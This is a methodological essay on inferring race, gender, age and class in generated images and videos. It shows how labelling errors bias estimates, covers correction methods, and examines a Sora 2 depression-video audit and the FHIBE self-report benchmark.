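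These differences can affect which image generator looks more biased. In *Ethical-Lens*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored generators for gender imbalance with GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, and with HEIM, a benchmark for image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored as more imbalanced than version 2.0 with GPT-4V (0.777 against 0.674), but as less imbalanced with HEIM (0.559 against 0.622). The two methods may calculate imbalance differently as well as label people differently, but a reader who saw only one set of scores would not know that the ranking was uncertain.

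Haman reviews research in which small changes to a prompt, or simply running it again, pushed reliability below accepted thresholds. The order of the answers can also affect the labels, because some models are biased towards option "A". For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, the researchers shuffled the options for each image.

### When the trade is worth making

Software makes possible some studies that would be too large for human coders. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers about 200 million people. A coder who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 280 years of full-time work. Haman reports that several leading models can code 50,000 short texts for a few dollars. Software also doesn't tire, and it applies the same standards throughout a collection as long as the version and settings stay the same.

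The drawback of a classifier is that it applies one labelling scheme to everyone. If two human coders draw the border between White and Latino differently, researchers can see from their disagreement that the border is uncertain. A single classifier doesn't reveal this uncertainty, and it repeats its errors in every study that uses it, so ten audits that all rely on FairFace are not ten independent findings about race. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* warns that its own method could turn passing human biases into "a seemingly objective ground truth for future AI systems". Errors can also be more common for some groups than others. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), gender classifiers mislabelled generated images of women more often than those of men.

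The best safeguard is to have at least two people label a random sample of the study's own images, including the unclear ones, and to publish their agreement with each other and with the software. The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one author checked 50 of the 8,100 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. The paper's main finding, that 76.4% of the figures looked male, would hold even at the higher rate, because the male share would still be above 60%. If the paper had found that 55% looked male, the same error rate could have erased that majority.

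For gender in clear portraits, software with a check like this can reasonably replace most human coding. For race, it makes sense only for categories that people can label consistently. For apparent class, there is not yet enough evidence to justify using it.

### The EU's rule on biometric categorisation

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, age or class. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images, which probably exempts most academic coding of photographs. It applies to real people, so labelling AI-generated figures should fall outside it. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and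 fines for breaking it have applied since 2 August 2025. Data protection law applies separately to photographs of real people.

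## What does an unreliable label do to a study's findings?

When coders apply a yes-or-no label such as "poor", they can miss people who belong in the category or include people who don't. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of people who belong in the category that coders put there. Specificity (Sp) is the share of people who don't belong that coders leave out. Both depend on what the researchers want the label to capture. For example, the same labels can have high sensitivity as a measure of whether film characters look poor to viewers, but low sensitivity as a measure of whether the characters are poor in the story.

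### How errors shrink a real gap

Suppose coders judge from clothing and setting whether the characters in a set of short films are poor, and the stories establish the right answer. Let p be the true share of poor characters. Coders correctly label Se × p of all characters as poor and wrongly label another (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), so they report

observed share = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p

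If a label has a sensitivity (Se) of 0.70 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.95, a true share of 40% in one set of films appears as 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 31%, and a true share of 10% in another set appears as 11.5%. The real gap is 30 points, but the measured gap is only 19.5, because these errors multiply any gap by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.65.

The errors lower the larger share and raise the smaller one. With these rates, the observed share is correct only if the true share is about 14%. For rare categories, the error can be larger than the true share. For example, if 2% of characters are poor, coders label 6.3% as poor.

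Collecting more images doesn't fix this. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applies the same formula to diagnoses in medical records. In its example, a disease has a true rate of 10%, and records with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 would show a rate of 16%. The standard error measures only the variation between samples, so a larger study would have a narrower confidence interval around the wrong figure.

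### How errors create a gap

So far, the coders have made errors at the same rate in both sets of films. Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential. If the rates differ between the groups a study compares, the errors are differential and can produce a gap where none exists.

Suppose two video generators each make films in which 20% of the characters are poor. The first generator gives every character an expensively furnished home, so coders recognize only 70% of its poor characters, compared with 90% of the second generator's. For both generators, they also wrongly label 5% of the other characters as poor. The coders would then report that 18% of the first generator's characters are poor and 22% of the second's. With 1,000 characters from each generator, this false gap would be statistically significant more often than not, and with 5,000 it almost always would be. Dark lighting that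 hides worn clothes in one generator's films could have the same effect.

Differential errors can also reverse a real gap. If the true shares were 20% for the first generator and 16% for the second, coders would report 18% and 18.6%.

If the expensive furniture misleads viewers as much as it misleads coders, the 18% and 22% may still be correct for a study of perception, and would be wrong only as a count of poor characters.

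Coders' expectations are another possible cause. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a European review of research on pesticides and health, warns that interviewers who know which people were exposed may question them differently about illness. Similarly, coders who know which generator made a film, and expect that generator to show more poverty, may look harder for signs of poverty. Researchers can withhold the generator's name, but coders may still recognize its films by the lighting or furniture.

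### Why kappa doesn't give the size of the bias

Suppose two coders both have the first set of error rates (Se 0.70, Sp 0.95) and make their errors independently. If q is the observed share, their kappa is

kappa = (Se + Sp − 1)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

When 20% of characters are poor, coders label 18% as poor (q) and kappa is 0.46. When 5% are poor, q is 8.25% and kappa is 0.27. Percent agreement rises from 84% to 89% as kappa falls. Labeling errors shrink a gap between groups by 35% in both cases.

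*Factors affecting intercoder reliability*, a simulation study, found that a less common coefficient, Maxwell's RE, was more robust than kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or AC1. For two categories, RE is twice the percent agreement, minus 1. It would be 0.68 for the coders at 20% prevalence and 0.78 at 5%, so it doesn't reveal the 35% loss either.

The same kappa can also come from very different errors. In each row below, 20% of characters are poor and the two coders err independently.

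| Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Observed share | A 30-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 12% | 16.5 points |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 18% | 19.5 points |
| 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 28% | 22.8 points |

A reader who knows only that kappa was 0.46 can't tell whether the study reported too little poverty or too much. If the coders make the same errors, kappa can also make their labels look far more accurate than they are. Two coders who missed the same 30% of poor characters and mislabelled the same 5% of the others as poor would have a kappa of 1, but the 30-point gap would still appear as 19.5 points.

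### Labels in a regression

Many studies use the label in a regression, a model that relates an outcome to one or more predictors. How errors in the label affect the findings depends on whether the label is the outcome or a predictor.

When apparent class is the outcome, non-differential errors shrink differences between groups, as described above, and also shrink the odds ratios that logistic regression estimates. True shares of 40% and 10% give an odds ratio of 6.0, but the observed shares of 31% and 11.5% give one of 3.5.

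If apparent class is the predictor, the loss also depends on how common the category is. Suppose films show poor characters alone 10 points more often than other characters, and 20% of characters are poor. With the same coders, 78% of the characters labelled poor really are, and so are 7% of those labelled not poor. The two labelled groups therefore differ by only 7 points in how often they appear alone. If 5% of characters are poor, the difference falls to 4 points. (For independent coders, kappa is the product of the two shrinkage factors. At 20% prevalence, that is 0.65 for an outcome times 0.70 for a predictor, or 0.46.)

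If apparent class is a control variable, labeling errors can make another variable look important. Suppose researchers ask whether films show Black characters receiving help more often than White characters, and want to rule out class as the explanation. In truth, 60% of poor characters and 20% of the others receive help, whatever their race, but 40% of the Black characters are poor, compared with 10% of the White ones. The researchers compare characters with the same class label, and the labels have the same error rates as before.

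| Characters compared | Black, shown receiving help | White, shown receiving help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 24% | 12 points |
| Labelled poor | 56.1% | 44.3% | 11.8 points |
| Labelled not poor | 27.0% | 21.4% | 5.6 points |

With correct class labels, the gap would be zero in both of the lower rows. The gap remains because Black characters in each labelled group are more likely than White characters to be poor. If the films had equal numbers of Black and White characters, a regression on race and apparent class would still show a gap of 6.7 points. The researchers would have removed less than half of the difference that class explains, and might well report the rest as an effect of race.

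Misclassification can exaggerate an effect, although researchers often assume it only makes findings more cautious. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) point out in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that this assumption holds for a linear regression with one predictor and non-systematic errors. With several predictors or a logistic model, even non-systematic errors can push an estimate away from zero, and systematic errors can push it in any direction.

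In one example, people had labelled 448,000 online comments as toxic or not. An automated classifier matched those labels 92% of the time but was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer had disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. When toxicity was the outcome, likes had a small negative effect with the classifier's labels but not with the human labels. When toxicity was a predictor of whether writers disclosed their identity, the classifier's errors distorted the coefficient for likes, although the data recorded likes correctly. Apparent race and class usually correlate with other variables, so mislabelling them could cause the same problem in a study of images.

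When errors only weaken a relationship, a larger sample can help researchers detect it, but the estimated correlation will still be too small. The tutorial *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research* calculates that a study with two coders as reliable as those in the tutorial's example needs about 158 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, compared with about 85 if the ratings were error-free. *Statistical Power in Content Analysis Designs* (2021) uses simulations to show that the reliability a study needs depends on its sample size, the size of the effect and what coders do when unsure, so no single cut-off suits every study.

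### Correcting the estimates

Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the formula for a share:

true share = (observed share − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For an observed 31%, this gives (0.31 − 0.05)/0.65 = 40%. With more than two categories, the correction uses a table of how often coders confuse each category with every other, instead of sensitivity and specificity.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this kind of correction on AI-generated faces. They compared several automated classifiers with crowd workers' gender labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two generators. For one generator, the crowd workers labelled 64.2% of the faces female. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% reported 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy reported 53.2%, which would make the generator look almost balanced. Correction raised these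 estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%.

The most accurate classifier had a relative error of about 5% for that generator. Teo and colleagues note that earlier papers on making generators fairer reported improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, so some of those improvements may have been smaller than the error in measuring them.

The correction worked because the researchers had good estimates of the classifiers' error rates. Correcting with the wrong rates can increase the error. If the true share is 10%, sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity is 0.90, the observed share is 16%. Researchers who believed that specificity was 0.95 would adjust that figure to 16.9%.

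Imprecise estimates of sensitivity and specificity also make the true share uncertain. If sensitivity is estimated at 0.70 from a sample of 40 characters who are poor, its 95% interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.84. An observed share of 31% could then correspond to a true share of anywhere from 33% to 51%, even if specificity is known exactly.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues used simulated data to test four ways of correcting regressions for misclassification. Each combined a classifier's labels for 1,000 to 10,000 items with human labels for 100 to 400 of them. The classifiers were only 72–74% accurate. The table shows which methods recovered the true effect of a misclassified predictor and which recovered the true effects on a misclassified outcome.

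| Method | Predictor, random errors | Predictor, systematic errors | Outcome, random errors | Outcome, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels, uncorrected | No | No | No | No |
| Human labels only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration (predicts the true label from the other data) | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Multiple imputation (fills in the missing human labels many times) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
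| Pseudo-likelihood (uses only summary error rates) | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the simulation with systematic errors in a predictor, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. The researchers developed maximum likelihood adjustment, which weights each possible true label for an item by how likely it is, given the classifier's label and the item's other variables. The method needs a correct model of how the errors arise. The main simulations used one, but a real study may not.

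Human labels alone gave less precise estimates that were still correct on average, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to try human coding first and add a classifier only if the sample proves too small. Of 48 published studies that they reviewed, 85% reported how accurate their text classifier was, but only one corrected for misclassification.

Newer methods correct for labeling errors without a model of them. The best known are design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, both from 2023. Suppose software labels 31% of 10,000 characters as poor. Coders the researchers trust label a random 500 of them and find 39% poor, where the software found 30%. The software is about 9 points too low, so the corrected share is 31 + 9 = 40%. The methods extend the same idea to regression.

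According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), design-based supervised learning remains valid however biased the software is, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling. The gain in precision over human labels alone can be modest. In the example, with the error rates used throughout, the corrected share is about as precise as one estimated from 790 human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can gain precision by keeping a language model's probability for each category instead of only its top answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for these corrections, including the R package dsl.

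### When there is no trusted answer

All of these methods need a reference sample with labels that researchers can treat as correct. For apparent race and class, the labels available for this purpose usually come from the same sort of coder and have the same sort of errors.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated studies with unreliable reference labels. Two coders labelled 5,000 of 50,000 items, and their errors overlapped because some items were hard for everyone. The true coefficient was 1. Chew and Williams estimated it from the software's scores alone, from one coder's labels alone, and with a standard correction that treated the coders' majority label as correct. Across all methods and scenarios, the estimates were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

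The estimates became accurate when an adjudicator, whose decisions counted as correct, reviewed 10–25% of the items that the two coders had labelled. Chew and Williams recommend concentrating on disagreements but also sending the adjudicator some items on which the coders agreed, to find the errors they share. The method estimates the result the adjudicator would have got by labelling every item, so if the adjudicator has a biased view of who looks poor, the corrected result will have the same bias.

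Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a correction that needs no reference sample. It takes three or more imperfect labels for each item, estimates each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement, as the Dawid–Skene model does, and uses those rates to correct the regression. The labellers' errors must be independent of one another once the model accounts for the true label and recorded features of the item, such as image quality.

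They tested the new method on simulated data modelled on 12,973 political advertisements, where this condition held by design. When they treated the majority vote of the three best labels as correct, the 95% confidence interval contained the true coefficient in only 1.8% of runs. It did so in 54% of runs with a majority vote of 15 labels, and in 95% with the new method and three labels.

Results on real data were more mixed. Egami and Shin used labels from three language models to estimate how accusations of wrongdoing affected whether Chinese officials passed complaints upwards. Expert labels for all 1,412 complaints gave a coefficient of −1.04. Each model's labels used alone gave values from −1.87 to −0.39, and the new method gave −0.84. Across repeated resamples of the data, the new method's intervals contained the expert figure 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised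 learning with 500 expert labels.

The method is risky for apparent race and class because labellers may make the same errors, which breaks the independence condition. If they all read a dark room as a sign of poverty, a record of the lighting may let the model allow for it. But if they all associate certain faces with poverty, researchers may not know to record the features responsible. With exactly three yes-or-no labels, the data can't reveal that the condition has failed. A fourth label makes some tests possible, but passing them doesn't prove independence.

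In some studies, researchers can create a reference. For a study of identity, they can ask real people how they identify. For a study of perception, they could ask a large random sample of the intended audience to label some of the images and treat the majority's answer as correct. The sample would be expensive, and using only the majority's answer would hide disagreement among viewers. If neither the prompt nor the story establishes how rich a generated character is, an audience sample is probably the only reference available for class.

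Without a reference to check labels against, researchers can still work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. *Detection of crown-like structures in breast adipose tissue and clinical outcomes*, a study of African-American and White women with breast cancer, corrected its results for errors in detecting a tissue marker. Assuming a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% changed the odds ratio between race and the marker only from 1.16 to 1.23. The survival analysis repeated the correction 50,000 times with different plausible error rates.

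The same approach works for the two sets of films in which coders labeled 31% and 11.5% of characters as poor. If sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.90, specificity is between 0.90 and 0.99, and both are the same in each set, the true gap is between 22 and 39 points. For labeling errors to explain the whole gap at a specificity of 0.95, coders would need a sensitivity of about 0.90 in the first set and 0.26 in the second. Lighting or furniture would rarely change sensitivity that much, so some of the gap is probably real. Sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.70 would be enough to explain the 4-point gap between the two generators.

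## When should an inferred label be dropped from the analysis?

Researchers may have to drop a label if it is too unreliable to support the claim and they have no reference sample to correct it with. For example, in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, a study of 100 Sora 2 videos made from the prompt "Depression", Flathers and colleagues set a rule for unreliable fields before they coded the videos. They published agreement figures for both the fields they excluded and the ones they kept.

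### What the Sora 2 study excluded

The two coders labelled each figure's gender, race and class, and estimated its age by decade. The researchers analysed only one coder's labels and used the other's to measure agreement. Their rule for excluding unreliable fields had no numerical cut-off.

| Field | Agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement | Rough 95% interval for kappa | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
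| Gender | 100% | 1.00 | Not recoverable | – | Kept |
| Age | 89% | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.03–0.73 | Kept |
| Race | 68% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.40–0.66 | Excluded |
| Apparent class | 56% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.02–0.38 | Excluded |

The article gives the agreement and kappa. Rearranging the formula for kappa recovers the chance agreement:

pe = (po − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For age, this is (0.89 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.82. (For gender, the formula gives zero divided by zero.)

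The intervals are less certain because the article doesn't state how many figures the coders compared, or whether "unclear" counted as a category. There was probably about one figure per video, since nearly all figures appeared alone and the 68% of App figures that looked male would be 34 out of 50. The intervals are therefore calculated for 100 figures, using the approximate standard error given earlier. With only 50 figures, they would be about 1.4 times as wide.

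### Was it consistent to keep age and drop race?

Flathers and colleagues did not use kappa consistently to decide which labels to drop. Any cut-off that excludes race at 0.53 also excludes age at 0.38. They also excluded facial expression at 0.49, but they kept hoodies (0.29) and rain (0.23) and reported counts of both in the abstract. They attribute the low agreement on objects to the main coder tagging common items more thoroughly than the second coder did. That is plausible, but it means that the count of 194 hoodies partly depends on how thorough the main coder was.

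The four demographic decisions are consistent when judged by percent agreement, since any cut-off between 68% and 89% would produce them. The researchers attribute the low kappa for age to its restricted range, another case of the kappa paradox, because 88% of the figures were in the 20–30 bracket. With so few figures of other ages, the interval for kappa runs from almost no agreement beyond chance to a fairly good level, so we can't tell from these videos how well the coders distinguish ages.

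Keeping age was still right for the main claim, that the figures were predominantly young adults, because the claim holds with either coder's labels. The two coders disagreed on 11% of figures, so their totals for any one category can differ by at most 11 points. One coder put 88% of figures in the 20–30 bracket, so the other must have put at least 77% there. The chance agreement of 0.82 implies that the second coder's share was above 90%.

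For race, the totals could differ by up to 32 points. A similar claim can't be made about a dominant racial category, since the chance agreement of 0.32 is about what three equally common groups would produce.

The age labels support very little beyond that one claim. Suppose that, out of 100 figures, both coders put the same 85 in the 20–30 bracket, agreed on another bracket for 4 and disagreed on 11. If one coder put 88 figures in the 20–30 bracket in total and the other put 93 there, kappa would be 0.37, very close to the published value. The coders would have agreed on only 4 of the 15 figures that either placed outside that bracket. The study therefore can't show how many figures looked middle-aged, or whether the App's figures looked older than those from the developer interface (the API).

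Some of the disagreement was probably avoidable, because a figure who looked 30 fit two of the codebook's age brackets, "20-30" and "30-40".

### Grounds for dropping a label

An inferred label should be dropped when its reliability is too low for the intended use. A moderate kappa can be enough if the finding is large. In one study, coders agreed poorly on whether videos showed a deterioration, so the researchers merged "deterioration" with "no shift". Agreement on the resulting two categories was 85%, with a kappa of 0.69. The main result was large, with 39 of 50 App videos showing a recovery, compared with 7 of 50 API videos.

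The second coder therefore disagreed with the first on about 15 videos. Even if every disagreement had narrowed the gap, it would have fallen from 32 videos to 17, or from 64 percentage points to 34. The labels are reliable enough to support that finding, but they would not be reliable enough to support a gap of five videos.

If coders disagree on d% of the items, switching coders can change the gap between two groups of equal size by up to 2d percentage points. For apparent class, coders disagree on 44% of items, so switching coders could in principle change the gap between the App and the API by up to 88 points, enough to erase almost any gap. Real disagreements rarely all shift the gap in the same direction, but class is clearly too unreliable for this comparison.

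**Errors probably differ between the groups.** The App videos were brighter and averaged about three cuts, while the API videos averaged fewer than one. A typical API figure stayed in a dim bedroom throughout, whereas many App figures ended up outdoors in sunlight. The codebook used setting as one of its cues for class, so coders could easily have mistaken a dark bedroom for a sign of poverty or overlooked poverty when a figure was in a sunny park.

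The coders also knew which videos came from the App, because the two interfaces looked different. Additional coders would see the same dark bedrooms, so a comparison of apparent class would be doubtful even if kappa reached 0.80.

Software can have the same problem. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of two older models with people's self-reported pronouns. BLIP-2 got the pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". CLIP's probability of giving a gender-neutral label was 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", so discarding its neutral labels would remove a larger share of the people who use "he".

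An inferred label should be dropped when the research question requires self-identification. For example, coders' labels are the wrong measure for studying whether Latino people are under-represented among TikTok users who post about their own depression, even if kappa is 0.95.

**There is no reference sample.** The one-word prompt doesn't specify a class, so the Sora 2 labels can't be checked against it. Researchers could once have generated new videos of characters described as rich or poor and measured how often coders recognised them. But OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI shut down both the model and the app. Researchers can still ask the study's corresponding author for the original videos and show them to a sample of viewers, whose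 judgments would provide a reference for how the figures look.

If the research question is about people's identity, researchers can't use an inferred label at all. If the label's errors differ between groups, they can't use it to compare those groups, but an overall description may still be sound. Low reliability is the easiest problem to fix, provided the researchers can get a reference sample.

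### Excluding from a test, describing and never coding

Researchers can drop a label in three ways. They can exclude it from statistical tests but still describe the assigned labels and their uncertainty. They can leave it out of the results altogether, as Flathers and colleagues did with race and class. Or they can decide not to code it at all.

Suppose that, out of 100 figures, both coders label 35 White and only one coder labels another 25 White. A paper could report that 35–60% of the figures looked White to these coders. That range rules out the claim that nearly everyone looked White, but it doesn't show whether most did, and it shouldn't go into a regression. It also covers only these two coders, and a third coder's count might fall outside it.

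For the Sora 2 study, it would be reasonable to use gender for descriptions and comparisons, use age only to describe the majority, and publish both coders' racial breakdowns without running statistical tests on them. The study would mention class only to report that the coding failed.

The gender results are also imprecise, despite perfect agreement on gender. The App's figures were 68% male and the API's were 59% female. If the rest of the API's figures were male, the gap in the male share is 27 percentage points, but with about 50 figures in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 46 points.

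Not coding a label saves work and, for photographs of real people, avoids creating a file of guesses about them. It makes sense when the research question requires self-identification or when the images rarely contain the necessary cues. A small pilot can reveal the second problem. If coders' agreement on class in 50 figures had matched the study's final result, the 95% interval for kappa would have run from about −0.05 to 0.45, which is low enough to stop. The drawback of not coding a label is that it won't be available for later reanalysis.

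### Does dropping race leave an audit silent?

Race is one of the main things people want to know about from an audit of an image or video generator, and an audit that omits it can be mistaken for one that checked and found no problem. The depression study reports the gender and age of the figures in Sora 2's videos, but readers can't learn from it whether the generator mostly associates depression with White people.

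*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), another audit of OpenAI's video generator, kept race in its analysis. The researchers generated videos from prompts such as "A librarian eating lunch". Three coders recorded whether each video showed a recognisable person and, if so, the person's perceived gender and race, with "Other" and "Can't answer" as options. The majority vote became the final label. The researchers state that nobody can determine a person's racial or gender identity from appearance, and they limit their claims to perceived race and gender.

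This design gives a stronger basis for keeping the race label than a two-coder design, but that decision still depends on how well the coders agreed before the vote, which the paper also reports.

Flathers and colleagues' decision to drop race was defensible, given the labels they had. But their videos lasted 10 or 12 seconds, so watching all 100 takes about 18 minutes. A panel of 20 viewers would have needed about six hours in total, plus time to answer. In a small audit, leaving out race is partly a choice about where to put effort. If researchers can't run a panel, publishing both coders' labels with a clear warning still gives readers more information than leaving race out.

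### When disagreement is the finding

Another objection is that low agreement may itself be a finding, which researchers lose if they drop the label. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kathirgamalingam and colleagues surveyed crowd workers about their experience and awareness of marginalisation, then analysed how they labelled racism in texts. Workers who were affected by marginalisation, or aware of it, labelled the texts systematically differently from others. Bruns (2024), in *Paying Attention to Marginalised Groups in Human and Computational Content Coding*, an account of Kathirgamalingam's conference talk, describes the texts as German news reports.

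Kathirgamalingam and colleagues recommend "inclusive annotation", which means recruiting coders who have lived experience of the subject or are aware of it, even though this will add variation. Training all coders to agree, or dropping the variable, would hide a real difference in how people read the news.

The argument applies only partly to apparent race and class. Someone who has experienced racism may notice things in a news report that others miss, but it is less clear that any coder has better evidence than another about the race of a generated figure. The argument fits class better, because a coder who grew up poor may recognise signs of poverty that a wealthier colleague overlooks.

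*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* offers a useful criterion. It defines "valid disagreement" as disagreement that reflects real ambiguity in the material and that other coders would reproduce, unlike careless mistakes, which would not reappear in the same places.

Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, show how common disagreement can be even when the subject is as simple as birds, pizza or nurses. They collected 10,668 pairs of an image and a proposed label, and had 19 coders from the United States, India and Canada judge whether each label fitted. For the pairs that people and software had judged differently, or that had divided the first coders, they collected 14 more judgements. They called a pair ambiguous if neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the votes, and 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous. (Contestants had picked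 the images to fool software, so the rate for ordinary photographs should be much lower.)

Parrish and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources: ambiguous images, coders' backgrounds and the way the researchers define the task. Disagreement from the first two can be a finding, but disagreement from a badly defined task reflects a flaw in the study, like the overlapping age brackets in the Sora 2 codebook.

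Flathers and colleagues attribute the low agreement on race to the many biracial and ethnically ambiguous figures. That would be an interesting fact about the generator, but two coders can't establish it, because any disagreement between them could come from the figure, their backgrounds or a mistake.

Researchers could test whether viewers disagree because the figures are ambiguous or because the viewers are careless. They could show the same videos to two separate panels of, say, 20 viewers each, and calculate the share of each panel that sees each figure as Latino. The two sets of shares will correlate strongly across figures if the figures are ambiguous, because the same figures will split both panels, and weakly if viewers are just careless. Comparing panels from different countries would show whether the split depends on who is looking.

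Until researchers have done something like this, they should describe the disagreement as unexplained. A kappa of 0.53 measures agreement between two people's labels, so it doesn't establish that viewers in general are divided.

### Dropping a label after seeing the results

Researchers who decide which labels to drop after seeing the results can, even without meaning to, keep the ones that gave the answer they expected. Suppose an audit compares two generators on five traits, and they don't really differ on any of them. With the usual 5% significance threshold and independent tests, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one trait shows a significant difference. If the researchers then exclude some of the other traits as unreliable, the false result will look like the result of a planned test.

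A rule set in advance reduces the risk that researchers will drop labels to suit their results, but a rule without a numerical threshold still leaves plenty of room for judgement. A reader couldn't tell from Flathers and colleagues' codebook alone that race would be dropped and age kept, though nothing suggests that they chose their exclusions for that reason.

A label that passes a numerical cut-off for agreement can still produce a wrong result. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, criticise a common practice in text analysis, in which researchers refine their coding until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them. They show that this can severely bias the estimates.

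Researchers can guard against both problems by repeating the analysis with different versions of the labels. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), a study of how language models respond to news headlines, is a good example, though its labels describe topics, not people. Two researchers decided which of 600 headlines were about race, immigration or policing, seeing the headlines in random order and without each other's labels. They had fixed the coding rules before any analysis.

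They then reran the analysis using each coder's labels, the headlines both coders had selected, the headlines either had selected, a broader definition, and labels produced with the help of a language model. The main count was always between 80 and 82 out of 92. They also released all the labels.

The same check can expose a fragile result. Suppose two coders label 100 figures from each of two generators as poor or not poor.

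| Labels used | Generator 1: poor | Generator 2: poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Coder B | 22 | 24 | −2 |
| Both coders wrote "poor" | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Either coder wrote "poor" | 37 | 30 | 7 |

Kappa is 0.43 for the first generator and 0.46 for the second, so the coders seem equally reliable on both. If the researchers analyse only coder A's labels, the gap between the generators is just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but with coder B's labels the gap disappears. The researchers should drop the comparison, whatever cut-off they set for kappa. A study that analyses one coder's labels, as the Sora 2 study did, should at least report the result with the other coder's labels too.

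### Asking people instead

Researchers who need to know how people identify can ask them when collecting the images. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues built to test computer-vision systems for bias, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. These people consented to this use and were paid.

The FHIBE image benchmark had participants report their own age, pronouns and ancestry instead of having coders label race. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, list avoiding "socially constructed concepts, such as race or ethnicity" among the ways the team made labelling less subjective. For ancestry, participants chose one or more world regions and could add subregions such as Western Africa. Xiang and colleagues consider ancestry more stable than racial categories, which vary by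 country. They asked for pronouns rather than gender identity partly because pronouns are more public.

Participants also described visible traits such as their apparent skin tone and hairstyle, and checkers could correct these descriptions. Coders only did tasks such as outlining bodies and judging the angle of the head. On a test set of 70 images, labels for visible traits matched more than 80% of the time within each company that collected the data, but only about 70% of the time between companies. Agreement on outlines and similar markings was about 90% or higher. Limiting labels to visible traits does not guarantee high agreement.

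Hutiri and Hoag write that no reliability tests are possible for age, pronouns and ancestry, because no second person can know the answer. Researchers could still ask the same people again some months later and count how many change their answers.

Self-reports can also be false. Some people may have submitted photographs of strangers, and the companies paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to pretend to belong to one. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online by hand for a random 400 of the remaining people and removed the 14 (3.5%) they found. The excluded images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Errors in self-reported data can therefore also differ between groups.

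The approach is expensive. The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept just over a third of them, so each image kept cost about $30. The team spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, which brought the cost to about $74 per image kept, not counting pay for the 25 staff who worked on it at various points.

FHIBE is mainly useful here as a reference sample. A researcher can test a gender classifier against the reported pronouns, compare its error rates across groups, and then decide whether to trust it. The error rates may not carry over to other images, because FHIBE's subjects are mostly close to the camera and centred in the frame. FHIBE can't replace coders in studies of generated figures or of how audiences see people, and researchers can't ask the people in most advertisements or old films about themselves.

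### A procedure for deciding

1. Write down the claim that the label will support, and whether it concerns how people look or how they identify. If it concerns identity, ask the people or find their own statements. If neither is possible, leave the label out of the codebook.
2. Before coding, fix the categories, the rule for "unclear", any planned merger and the measure of agreement. Set the cut-off for each use separately, because a claim about a large majority can tolerate more disagreement than a comparison between groups. For a comparison, estimate the smallest gap that would matter and check how much disagreement it could survive.
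3. Run a pilot with about 50 people from the study's own images, including the hard cases. If the coders disagree, revise the codebook and test it on new images. Stop here if the images don't contain the cues.
4. Have at least two coders label the full set independently, without knowing which group each image belongs to, if the images allow it.
5. Calculate agreement for each category, with an interval, before anyone compares the groups.
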